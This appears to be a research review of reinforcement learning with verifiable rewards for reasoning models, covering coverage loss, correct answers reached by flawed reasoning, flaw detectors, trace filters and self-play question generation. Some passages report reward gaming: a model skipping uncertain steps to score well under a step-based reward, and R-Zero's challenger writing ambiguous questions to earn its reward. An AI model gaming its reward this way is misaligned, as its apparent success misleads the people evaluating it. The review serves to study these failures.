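In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems), with eight attempts per problem. The share of training weight on problems that the model solved in seven or eight of those attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

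Most of the later training had little benefit. After the fifth epoch, the model's pass rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on separate MATH problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The mathematics of pass@k explains why such training can't widen coverage much. For a problem with pass rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a small increase in p raises it by about

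k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times that increase. If p is 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so further practice can't noticeably increase it. But that practice can make the model favour a few familiar solutions, and solutions to other problems may become less likely as a result.

To test this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Training only on problems it had never solved raised pass@256 above its starting value on the harder benchmarks, while training on problems it had solved more often tended to lower it.

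In this setup, a model can learn even from problems it never solved. Each failed trace gets a reward of −1, so training makes those traces less likely and leaves more probability for others. GRPO, by contrast, ignores a group if every attempt fails. This setup also avoids the problem of flawed successes, because it trains on no accepted traces.

A model can solve some problems that it fails eight times in a row. If its pass rate on a problem is 5%, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, but it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

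The researchers turned these findings into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It gives 67% of its weight to problems with no successes, 23% to those with one and the rest to those with two or three. It ignores problems with four or more. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the results were:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 |
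| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 | 96.6 |

The method's single-attempt accuracy was 1.9 points lower than GRPO's, but it kept the wider coverage. Part of its benefit may come from another setting, which reduces the reward for each success to 0.3 and so emphasizes avoiding failures. Stopping ordinary training early also preserved some coverage, with a similar loss in single-attempt accuracy. These results all come from one run per method.

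*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that more attempts on easy training problems can lower pass@k, while more attempts on hard ones improve it. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on hard problems helped a model solve problems it had never solved, but prolonged training made it forget easier ones.

These coverage measures still rely on final answers. Wang and colleagues found that false positives inflate pass@N more than other measures, so some of the lost coverage may have been lucky answers. The overtraining study also counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right, which gives a model more than one chance to guess. The fall in pass@256 therefore clearly shows fewer right answers across many attempts, but it is weaker evidence of fewer sound methods.

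### Studies that looked at the reasoning

HS-STaR, DART-Math, B-STaR, Yadav and colleagues' experiments and the overtraining study don't report what share of correct-answer traces contain flawed reasoning at each difficulty level. Yadav and colleagues describe longer traces in which the reasoning went wrong, but they didn't grade the reasoning behind right answers. Rao and colleagues' human ratings and the model ratings in Chen and colleagues' study of unlearnable problems are the more direct evidence that hard problems produce worse accepted traces.

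*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports accuracy tests and some analysis of reasoning traces. Medium-difficulty problems gave the largest gains, easy ones smaller but stable gains, and hard ones the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. But adding harder problems almost always helped if the model had solved them at least once in eight attempts. This supports including borderline problems but not much harder ones.

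The researchers read the rewarded traces from harmful hard problems and also tracked patterns of activity inside the model. Training on hard problems often weakened patterns associated with reasoning and strengthened those associated with surface details, such as the letters that label points in geometry. However, the researchers identified the reasoning patterns partly by how active these were on a chosen list of words, so a change in them doesn't show whether the steps are valid. They also didn't report how often accepted traces were flawed at each difficulty level.

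They then tried to make the hard problems easier by rewriting them to work backwards. For example, "How much do three tickets cost at $5 each?" becomes "Some tickets at $5 each cost $15. How many are there?" Training on the original hard problems gave an average accuracy of 30.9% on five benchmarks, while training on the rewritten ones gave 36.9%, about the same as the full dataset's 36.7%. But a problem with four numbers can produce up to eight rewritten versions, so the gain may come from having more problems as well as easier ones.

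## Detecting and penalising flawed reasoning

A developer can keep very hard problems and check the reasoning behind each right answer, then reduce the reward for flawed traces or remove them from the training data. Ding and colleagues reduce the reward in Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), a method that appeared in October 2025 and works within RLVR.

### Flawed traces over a training run

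Ding and colleagues first had Qwen3-32B judge traces that reached the right answer, generated by Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 1.7B. The range quoted earlier, 20–40% of traces flawed, comes from these three models.

In one AIME problem, Alice picks a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is one of Alice's numbers. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to add up Alice's numbers. They are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which sum to 55. Qwen2.5-Math miscounted the sets and tried the whole numbers from 1 to n for several values of n. None fitted, but it settled on 1 to 10, which also sum to 55.

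The false-positive share was highest on problems with low pass rates. Ding and colleagues treat the pass rate as a stage of learning, so they infer that a model reaches right answers first by bad reasoning and later by sound reasoning. But they compared different problems at a single moment. Their result repeats the pattern that Rao and colleagues found, and doesn't show the solutions to any one problem changing from flawed to sound.

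They also tracked Qwen2.5-Math 7B during a training run. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the false-positive share stayed near 30%. They conclude that flawed reasoning persists because it earns the same reward as sound reasoning when the answer is correct.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found that reasoning improved slowly when they trained Qwen2.5 32B with rewards for right answers only. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning in each trace several times. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training, both on problems the untrained model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and on problems it had never solved. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier problems right almost every time, but a substantial fraction of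 its reasoning was still flawed.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound traces are more likely than flawed ones to reach the right answer. Suppose 20% of traces are sound and all of them pass, while 10% of the flawed ones pass. The overall pass rate is 28%, so in a large group each pass scores +1.60 and each failure −0.62. Sound traces therefore average +1.60 and flawed ones −0.40. But a flawed trace that passes also scores +1.60, so training strengthens a flawed method if it reliably reaches the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

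The flat share and the rising one may be compatible. Wen and colleagues calculated the share for each problem and then averaged over problems. If Ding and colleagues pooled all the right answers, newly solved hard problems could hide an improvement:

| | Right answers, easy problems | Flawed | Right answers, hard problems | Flawed | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 14 (70%) | 30% |
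| Late | 90 | 9 (10%) | 60 | 36 (60%) | 30% |

In this invented example, reasoning improves on both kinds of problem, but the overall share doesn't change. The two studies also used different models and judges, so other explanations are possible.

Zhang saw no growth in false positives in programming either. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed flat from the start in two model families and fell in a third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than taught the models to exploit weak tests.

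### Do flawed traces help at first?

In a trial run, Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to flag traces with flawed reasoning, and gave those traces the same reward as failures. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than in an ordinary run, but ended higher. They infer that correct answers reached by flawed reasoning speed up early learning but hold the model back once it can produce sound solutions.

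The later gain is good evidence that flawed traces do harm. The slow start is harder to interpret. On many problems a weak model's only successes are flawed, and if those count as failures, GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. The ordinary run may simply have had more to learn from. Some of the ordinary run's early lead could also have been lucky answers, since AIME scores count only final answers. Judging the reasoning in both runs early in training would help to settle this, because the stepping-stone account predicts that the ordinary run should soon have more sound solutions as well as more right answers.

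### How FAPO sets the reward

Running Qwen3-32B on every trace is slow, so FAPO trains a smaller detector.

1. Llama and Qwen models of various sizes solve the training problems. For each solution with a right answer, Qwen3-32B names the first faulty step, or reports that there is none. It does this three times, and the solution stays in the detector's training set only if all three verdicts agree.
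2. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learns to match these verdicts by reinforcement learning. It earns 1 for correctly calling a trace sound or flawed and −1 for getting this wrong. When it correctly calls a trace flawed, it loses a fraction of a point for naming the wrong step. If the first error in a ten-step trace is at step 4 and the detector names step 6, its reward is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.
3. The finished detector reads the reasoning model's traces during the main training run. A sound success earns 1, a flawed success 1 − λ, and a failure −1.
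4. GRPO scores each trace against its group's mean reward, as usual.

Step 2 includes the deduction because the detector has only two possible verdicts, so it can often guess correctly without finding the error.

By default λ is 1, so a flawed success gets a reward of 0, halfway between a sound success and a failure. Training makes flawed successes more likely if the group's mean reward is below 0 and less likely if it is above 0. The mean is the fraction of sound traces minus the fraction of failures, so FAPO encourages flawed successes while failures outnumber sound traces and discourages them once sound traces outnumber failures. The table shows this for two groups of eight attempts.

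| Group | Trace | Number | Score without penalty | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Sound success | 1 | +1.29 | +2.12 |
| | Flawed success | 2 | +1.29 | +0.71 |
| | Failure | 5 | −0.77 | −0.71 |
| Later in training | Sound success | 4 | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| | Flawed success | 2 | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| | Failure | 2 | −1.73 | −1.51 |

A majority of right answers isn't enough to cause the switch. In a group with two sound successes, three flawed successes and three failures, five of the eight answers are right, but the flawed traces still score +0.16.

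The penalty can have no effect on the hardest problems. If a group has one flawed success and seven failures, the flawed trace scores +2.65 both without the penalty and with any λ below 2. The penalty narrows the gap between the success and the failures, but dividing by the standard deviation restores it. FAPO's default therefore reinforces a lone flawed success as strongly as ordinary GRPO does. At λ = 2, the setting of the trial run, the flawed success counts as a failure and the group has no effect on training.

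For other values of λ, the switch comes when the ratio of sound traces to failures passes 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues tried three settings with the 7B model:

| λ | Ratio at which the switch comes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | never | 32.1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 1 (default) | 1 | 36.8 |
| 4/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |

These values of λ follow from the paper's formula. Its table lists 1/3 and −1/3 instead of 2/3 and 4/3, apparently giving the reward 1 − λ by mistake. The model did best when training began discouraging flawed traces earliest, which weakens the case for encouraging them at first. The comparison doesn't include λ = 2, so it's unclear whether it helps to score flawed traces above failures at all.

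### Results

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 32B, in percent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The false-positive share is based on Qwen3-32B's judgments.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, FAPO | False-positive share, ordinary reward | False-positive share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
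| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

Accuracy also rose on two other mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, and the average over all six went from 51.0% to 54.8%. Training took less than 20% longer. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems and the results have no error bars, so the gain on any one exam is uncertain, but improvement on all six benchmarks is fairly convincing.

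The fall in the false-positive share is less certain, because Qwen3-32B also labelled the detector's training data. If it misses some kind of flaw, the detector probably does too, and the reasoning model can keep that flaw without the final measurement showing it. Ding and colleagues therefore checked 20 correct answers per benchmark by hand. They found flaws in 15 of 60 traces from the ordinary model and 9 of 60 from FAPO's. This also suggests a fall, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

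FAPO barely changed the share on GPQA-Diamond. A guess is right a quarter of the time there, and the model had trained on mathematics.

These accuracy gains are much larger than the 0.2 points that Zhang's small programming models gained from stricter tests. One possible reason is that many of the programs the stricter tests rejected weren't wrong. Zhang audited every rewarded program that failed the stricter tests in the main experiment and found verified bugs in only 48% of them. Many of the other failures came from faults in the tests.

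### Detectors that flag sound work

A detector can miss flawed traces or flag sound ones. Ding and colleagues used precision and recall to measure both errors on traces with correct answers. Precision is the percentage of flagged traces that were flawed, and recall is the percentage of flawed traces that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0 | 66.2 |
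| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1 | 90.8 |
| FAPO's detector | 87.5 | 91.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught almost every flaw, but nearly a third of the traces it flagged were sound. Ding and colleagues found that such models often object to trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction. By contrast, the model judges in Rao and colleagues' study missed most of the flaws that human raters caught. Changing the judge can therefore raise or lower a false-positive share.

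A detector's precision also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of flawed traces and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 30% of traces are flawed, 79% of its flags are correct, but that share falls to 32% if only 5% of traces are flawed. So as a model improves, the same detector penalises more sound traces for each flawed one it catches.

Better detection led to better reasoning. When Ding and colleagues replaced their own detector with the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the reasoning model did worse.

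Finer-grained rewards can backfire, though. Ding and colleagues also tried to prevent gaps in the reasoning by rewarding a trace for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, which produced more gaps, and its progress stalled after a quick start.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses a separate marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 4-billion-parameter model uses the scheme to score each trace from 0 to 10, and this score replaces the answer check as the reward. In detecting flawed traces, this method had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model given a general list of flaws and 0.38 for a process reward model. Even so, 17.6% of the traces that scored 10 were flawed.

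With these rewards, Qwen3 4B soundly solved 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 26.7%. "Miracle steps", where the right result appears without a derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer derivations give more opportunities for mistakes. Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and judged whether solutions were sound, although a comparison with human annotators found no bias towards the new model.

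### Filters before fine-tuning

In a self-training loop that learns by imitation, a developer can remove suspect traces before training. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) presents CREST, which tests multiple-choice traces with follow-up questions. The model writes 16 traces per question, and CREST discards those with wrong answers. The model then rereads each remaining trace and labels each option separately as correct or incorrect, because a trace that supports its answer properly should also help to rule out the other options. CREST keeps the trace if the model makes no more mistakes on these follow-up questions than the developer allows.

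The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. "Best" is the allowance that gave the highest accuracy, and "strictest" allows no mistakes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, answer check only | Accuracy, best filter | Removed by best filter | Removed by strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor (logical reading) | 64.4 | 66.1 | 0.6% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.7 | 81.4 | 2% | 26% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.5 | 79.4 | 8% | 58% |

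Filtering also helped Gemma 7B and the smaller Phi-2 on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Luck alone is unlikely to explain gains in all nine comparisons, but it also seems unlikely that removing 224 of 34,520 traces raised accuracy on ReClor by 1.7 points. Part of the gain probably arose because Lee and colleagues tried several allowances and kept the best, while the unfiltered method had only one version.

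The follow-up score is also a rough measure of reasoning, because a model that agrees with every option still gets one follow-up right, the one about the correct option. With Phi-2, 69% of the ReClor traces that reached the right answer scored exactly one out of four. This may reflect Phi-2's tendency to agree more than the quality of its traces.

CREST's more informative second stage uses DPO to train the model to prefer traces that did well on the follow-ups over traces that reached the same right answer but did worse on them. ReClor's test set has an easy part, which a model can partly answer from superficial cues, and a hard part. Training on more of these preference pairs raised accuracy on the hard part and tended to lower it on the easy part, as one would expect if the model relied less on shortcuts.

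K-STaR, from Li and Zhang (2026), in *K-STaR*, presented at AAAI 2026, judges traces by how typical they are.

1. The model writes five lists of facts or rules that might help with a question, then ten traces from each list. Each step in a trace names the facts it uses.
2. Traces with wrong answers drop out, and K-STaR keeps the list that led to the most right answers.
3. A trace scores higher if the facts it uses, and the order in which it uses them, are common among the right-answer traces from that list. Up to three traces per question go into training.

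With Llama 3 8B, K-STaR's average accuracy on four datasets was 72.3% using both the answer check and the typicality score, 66.7% using only the answer check, and 64.8% using only the typicality score. This is a larger gain than CREST's, but K-STaR never tests whether a step is valid. If most right-answer traces share an error, the error raises their scores. If nine traces work out 17 × 6 by splitting 17 into 10 and 7, while a tenth subtracts 3 × 6 from 20 × 6, the tenth ranks last although it is just as sound.

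*Beyond Correctness* (2025) filters reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. The model writes more traces than the update needs, and a process reward model scores their steps. The filter keeps traces with right answers and high step scores, and one version also favours traces with wrong answers and low step scores. The step scores affect only which traces the model trains on. The reward still comes from the answer check, so the model has less to gain from writing steps just to get high step scores.

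### Does filtering cost diversity?

Any accurate filter removes more traces from hard problems, because their accepted traces are flawed more often. In the earlier mixture of 50 easy and 50 hard problems, 16 attempts per problem gave 50 accepted traces for easy problems and 34 for hard ones. A perfect filter would remove at most one of the 50 and about 24 of the 34, reducing the hard problems' share of the data from about 40% to 17%.

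Measured coverage would fall too, but no sound solutions would be lost, since those 24 traces contained none. The harm comes from false alarms. An easy problem in this example yields about 13 sound traces in 16 attempts, so losing a few matters little. A hard problem rarely yields more than one. If the filter wrongly removes that one, the problem drops out of training, and finding another sound trace would take about 50 attempts. Unusual methods may also be more likely to trigger false alarms, which would reduce approach diversity.

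Few studies have measured this drawback directly. Lee and colleagues counted how many traces each allowance removed, but not how many of those came from hard questions. On ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, even the strictest filter, which removed up to 58% of the traces, gave better accuracy than no filter. A milder filter did better still, which suggests that the strictest one removed useful traces.

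Li and Zhang tracked diversity over five rounds on CommonsenseQA. The proportion of distinct facts in the model's lists fell from 92% to 62%, and the share of traces that closely resembled others rose from 0% to 42%. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 78.1% in three rounds, then gained only half a point in the next two. A filter that rewards typical traces could well cause this loss of diversity, but Li and Zhang didn't run the same loop without it. Zeng and colleagues saw solutions become less diverse with an answer check alone, so the typicality score may not be the cause.

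Two studies measured how removing wrong answers, rather than flawed reasoning, from the training data affects accuracy, and their results disagree. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while one trained only on the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3%. On another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems, but the smaller training set could also explain the lower scores. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point difference there amounts to two problems.

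*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that in programming, removing incorrect solutions between two stages of fine-tuning caused almost no loss in pass@100, which changed by +0.1, −0.6 and +3.2 points on three benchmarks. Single-attempt accuracy improved on all three. Here too, the filtered runs had fewer examples because nothing replaced the discarded solutions.

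## When the model also writes the problems

The methods so far all start from problems with known answers. The most novel problems have none, because nobody has written them down. A model can write such problems, but then it also has to supply the answers it trains on, and these can be wrong.

### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model and no training problems. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers them. Each round has three steps.

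1. The challenger practises writing questions. The solver makes ten attempts at each one, and the most common answer becomes the question's label. If p̂ is the share of attempts that agree with the label, the challenger earns 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
2. The challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver votes on each in the same way. R-Zero keeps a question if its label won between three and seven of the ten votes.
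3. The solver trains on these questions with GRPO. A trace earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Before the penalty, a question that splits the solver's vote five to five earns the challenger a reward of 1, an eight-to-two split earns 0.4, and a unanimous vote earns nothing. The challenger therefore learns to write questions that the solver answers inconsistently. The reward is meant to find borderline problems, but p̂ measures only how consistent the solver's answers are, not how often they are right.

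### When the label is wrong

R-Zero can produce false positives like any other loop, but it can also give a problem the wrong label. Suppose the question is how much 3 tickets cost at 5 dollars each. Three of five attempts add the numbers and answer 8, while two multiply and answer 15, so the majority answer, 8, becomes the label. If the solver's next five traces split the same way, GRPO scores each wrong trace +0.82 and each sound one −1.22.

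The check here rejects the two sound traces and rewards a shared mistake, whereas with a known answer it would have rewarded the sound traces. A detector like FAPO's would not fix this, because it does not restore the reward to sound traces that fail the answer check. The probability argument for known answers doesn't apply either, because it assumes that every sound trace passes.

How often the label is wrong depends on how accurate each vote is. Assume for simplicity that each answer is just right or wrong, and that votes are independent. If each vote is right with probability p, the majority of five is right with probability

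p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

At p = 0.8, the vote is correct 94% of the time, so voting makes a good solver more reliable. At p = 0.4, it is correct 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, and about two in three labels would train the solver towards a wrong answer.

Keeping only the questions that split the vote changes these figures. With five votes, the closest split is three to two:

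| Accuracy of each vote | Label right, all questions | Chance of a 3–2 split | Label right after a 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 26% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 58% | 40% |

A label chosen by a 3–2 vote is only as reliable as a single vote, and such splits are more than twice as likely on the harder question. If the challenger writes equal numbers of both kinds of question, keeping only 3–2 splits lowers the share of correct labels from 63% to 52%. R-Zero's range of three to seven votes out of ten is wider, but it also discards the questions on which the solver's answers agree most.

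Real votes are not independent, because they all come from one model with the same misconceptions. In the extreme case, all five attempts at a question are right or all five make the same mistake. The majority is then right only as often as a single attempt, which is 80% of the time instead of the 94% expected from independent votes, or 40% instead of 32%. Adding more votes would not change this. R-Zero's filter would drop a question if every attempt made the same mistake, but would keep it if six in ten did.

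Wrong answers can also differ from one another. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread over a dozen values, the right answer will usually win the vote. The label is likely to be wrong when one particular mistake is more common than the right answer.

### Label accuracy over the rounds

Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from stronger models. GPT-4o answered 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and a second check, using answers from Gemini, also covered the fourth round. The table gives percentages for Qwen3 4B, along with the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

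| Round | Labels right, by GPT-4o | Labels right, by Gemini | Solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | | 42.2 | 46.5 |

The questions did get harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes on harder questions too, so its errors could explain some of the measured fall in label accuracy. Some of the questions probably also have no right answer.

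Voting still helped. The solver that voted on the third round's questions got only 45% of them right with a single answer, but 63% of its majority answers were right. The calculation for p = 0.4 is therefore too pessimistic for R-Zero, presumably because wrong answers differ from one another and split the vote, and because accuracy varies from question to question. The benefit from voting may be why the solver kept improving for two rounds after its labels had begun to get worse.

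Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause of the decline in the fourth round. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4B model peaked after the third, when 48.8% were right. These figures are for each model's best round, but the labels from the following round are more likely to have caused the damage. Those labels don't show an accuracy threshold below which performance falls, either. A 1.7B model lost 2.2 points in its third round, with 52.2% of labels right, and gained 1.2 in its fourth, with 45.2% right.

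Wrong labels can still do harm even without a common threshold, since small models may tolerate fewer of them. In another experiment, a single model played both challenger and solver. Measured against Gemini's answers, its labels were less accurate in every round, falling to 32.6% by the third, and its score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

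Training on the self-written questions first improved the results of later training on human ones. Qwen3 4B scored 49.0% after training on a labelled mathematics dataset alone, and 51.3% when two rounds of R-Zero came first. With three rounds, the score fell to 49.6%, even though the score from R-Zero alone was still rising. The 8B model gained more with each of the three rounds.

### Answers from running code

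A computer can supply the answers if the questions are about programs. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model write short Python programs with inputs, then runs each program to get its output. The model practises three kinds of task: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a stated output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples.

Before a task enters training, the program has to run without an error, avoid a list of risky packages and give the same output twice. That output is then the correct answer to "what does this program return?", unless the program has some randomness and the two runs happened to match. A program that returns 0 or 1 at random would pass the repeat check half the time.

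None of this checks the reasoning, because the reward depends only on the final output. Suppose a program returns True for even numbers and the input is 9. A trace that mistakes the program for a test for prime numbers also predicts False, since 9 isn't prime, and earns the full reward. Running the code prevents wrong labels, but such false positives are still as likely as with any other known answer. When the task is to write a program, the hidden examples offer some protection, since a program that only hard-codes the visible examples will fail them.

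Absolute Zero's reward for writing tasks may encourage false positives. A task gets no reward if all attempts succeed or all fail. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of attempts that fail. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets 0.875, and a task solved four times gets 0.5. The model is thus rewarded most for writing tasks it almost never solves, where a larger share of the successes should be flawed.

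*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of rewarding the challenger in a loop that takes its answers from documents. Average accuracy was 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6% with R-Zero's, and 44.9% with SPICE's own, which also peaks when half the attempts succeed. This fits the concern about rare successes, but rare successes also give the solver less to learn from, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

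Even so, Absolute Zero's training transferred well to mathematics, though it included no mathematics problems. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.5% to 38.4%, and the coding version's average from 23.9% to 39.1%. Such gains would be hard to explain if most of the rewarded reasoning were worthless. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the base model still limits what Absolute Zero can learn, and that Absolute Zero's outputs lose variety despite the reliable answers.

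The guarantee also weakens when a model describes a computed answer in ordinary language. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains a model on questions about videos and computes the answers by running code. The model's wording can still be ambiguous or reveal the answer, so a separate program checks that exactly one option is right and that the question doesn't reveal it.

### Adding documents and human examples

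Most questions can't be settled by running a program, so other successors to R-Zero bring in material from outside the model. In SPICE, the challenger reads one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer based on it, which the solver has to answer without seeing the document. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses human questions instead. Its method, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human examples at a time and adds human questions to the solver's training.

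The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. R-Few draws on 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions, and General-Reasoner trains on all of it.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
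| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both methods beat R-Zero at both sizes. The gains over the untrained 4B model are less reliable, because its average here includes a GSM8K score of 72.6%, while Huang and colleagues measured 87.8% for the same model. Using their GSM8K score alone would raise the untrained model's average by 1.7 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of documents directly. Their loop reached 43.9% accuracy with documents and 40.7% without them. The evidence for human examples is weaker. R-Few's solver trains on the human questions and their answers, so some of its gain may come from those reliable labels and not from better questions by the challenger. A model trained only on the same 1% or 5% would help to separate these effects, but Yu and colleagues didn't include one.

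Labels can still be wrong when answers are based on documents, because the challenger writes the answer and SPICE counts a question as valid if its format is correct. *WIST* (2026), which takes its documents from the web, adds a rule-based filter that removes malformed or unverifiable question-answer pairs.

Documents don't prevent flawed reasoning either. Liu and colleagues illustrate improved reasoning with a late trace in which the solver has to find a planet's distance from its star. The solver sets up the right equation but makes an error in the division, getting 149,708,489 km instead of about 149,707,626 km. The nearest option is 149,600,000 km either way, so the trace passes. This slip is trivial and the solution is otherwise good, but much larger errors would also pass with four widely spaced options.

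### Removing invalid questions

Some self-written questions have no right answer because they contradict themselves, leave out necessary information or can be read in several ways. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

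R-Zero's voting filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ambiguous questions, since these should produce little agreement. The challenger earns its reward by splitting the vote, and writing ambiguous questions is an easy way to do that.

Li and colleagues then tested whether invalid questions do harm. They trained one copy of Qwen3 4B on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 46.2% before training, 46.5% after training on the original set, and 49.9% after training on the repaired set. This comparison is better causal evidence than the falling label accuracy, because most of the data was the same in both runs. However, GPT-5.6-Sol is a strong model and may have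 improved the questions in other ways while repairing them.

Before the loop begins, R-Quest teaches the solver to recognize invalid questions, using 1,943 of R-Zero's questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled. In each round, the solver votes nine times on whether each question is valid. If most votes say it isn't, the challenger loses reward and the question stays out of training. R-Quest also compares each question with eight others in its batch, and gives the challenger no reward if any of them is essentially the same exercise.

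| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in five rounds | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Score after ten rounds | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Valid questions, round ten | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Right labels among valid questions, round ten | 2.1% | 54.7% |

R-Zero ended 11.6 points below the untrained model, while R-Quest was still improving slightly. *R-Diverse* (2026), which instead penalizes questions that need the same reasoning skills as earlier ones, reached 49.8% in the five-round comparison. When Li and colleagues removed the validity check from R-Quest, its score fell sharply in the later rounds. Removing the novelty check lowered the score less. Doubling the number of comparisons to 16 made the questions more varied but lowered the solver's scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

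R-Zero's 2.1% is about two right labels among 97 valid questions, with missing answers counted as wrong. R-Quest's 54.7% may be more surprising, because the solver reached its best score while nearly half its labels on valid questions were wrong. One possible explanation is that mistakes on different questions push the model in different directions, while sound methods reinforce each other. Li and colleagues didn't grade the traces, so it isn't clear how many right answers came from sound reasoning.

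R-Quest also depends on a stronger model, despite its ten independent rounds. In every round, a tenth of the solver's training data comes from questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, including 802 valid ones with checked answers. The same model judged whether the questions in the final comparison were valid, so it could have missed the same kinds of flaws that it missed when labelling the training data. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a verifier throughout to check that each problem is well posed, its solution is correct and its final answer is complete.

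The solver's validity check rejects many valid questions. On 297 test questions, the round-ten solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Losing valid questions matters less than it would with a fixed set of problems, because the challenger can write more. But if the solver tends to call a question invalid when it can't solve it, the check will remove the hardest valid questions first.

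## Many samples from a weaker model

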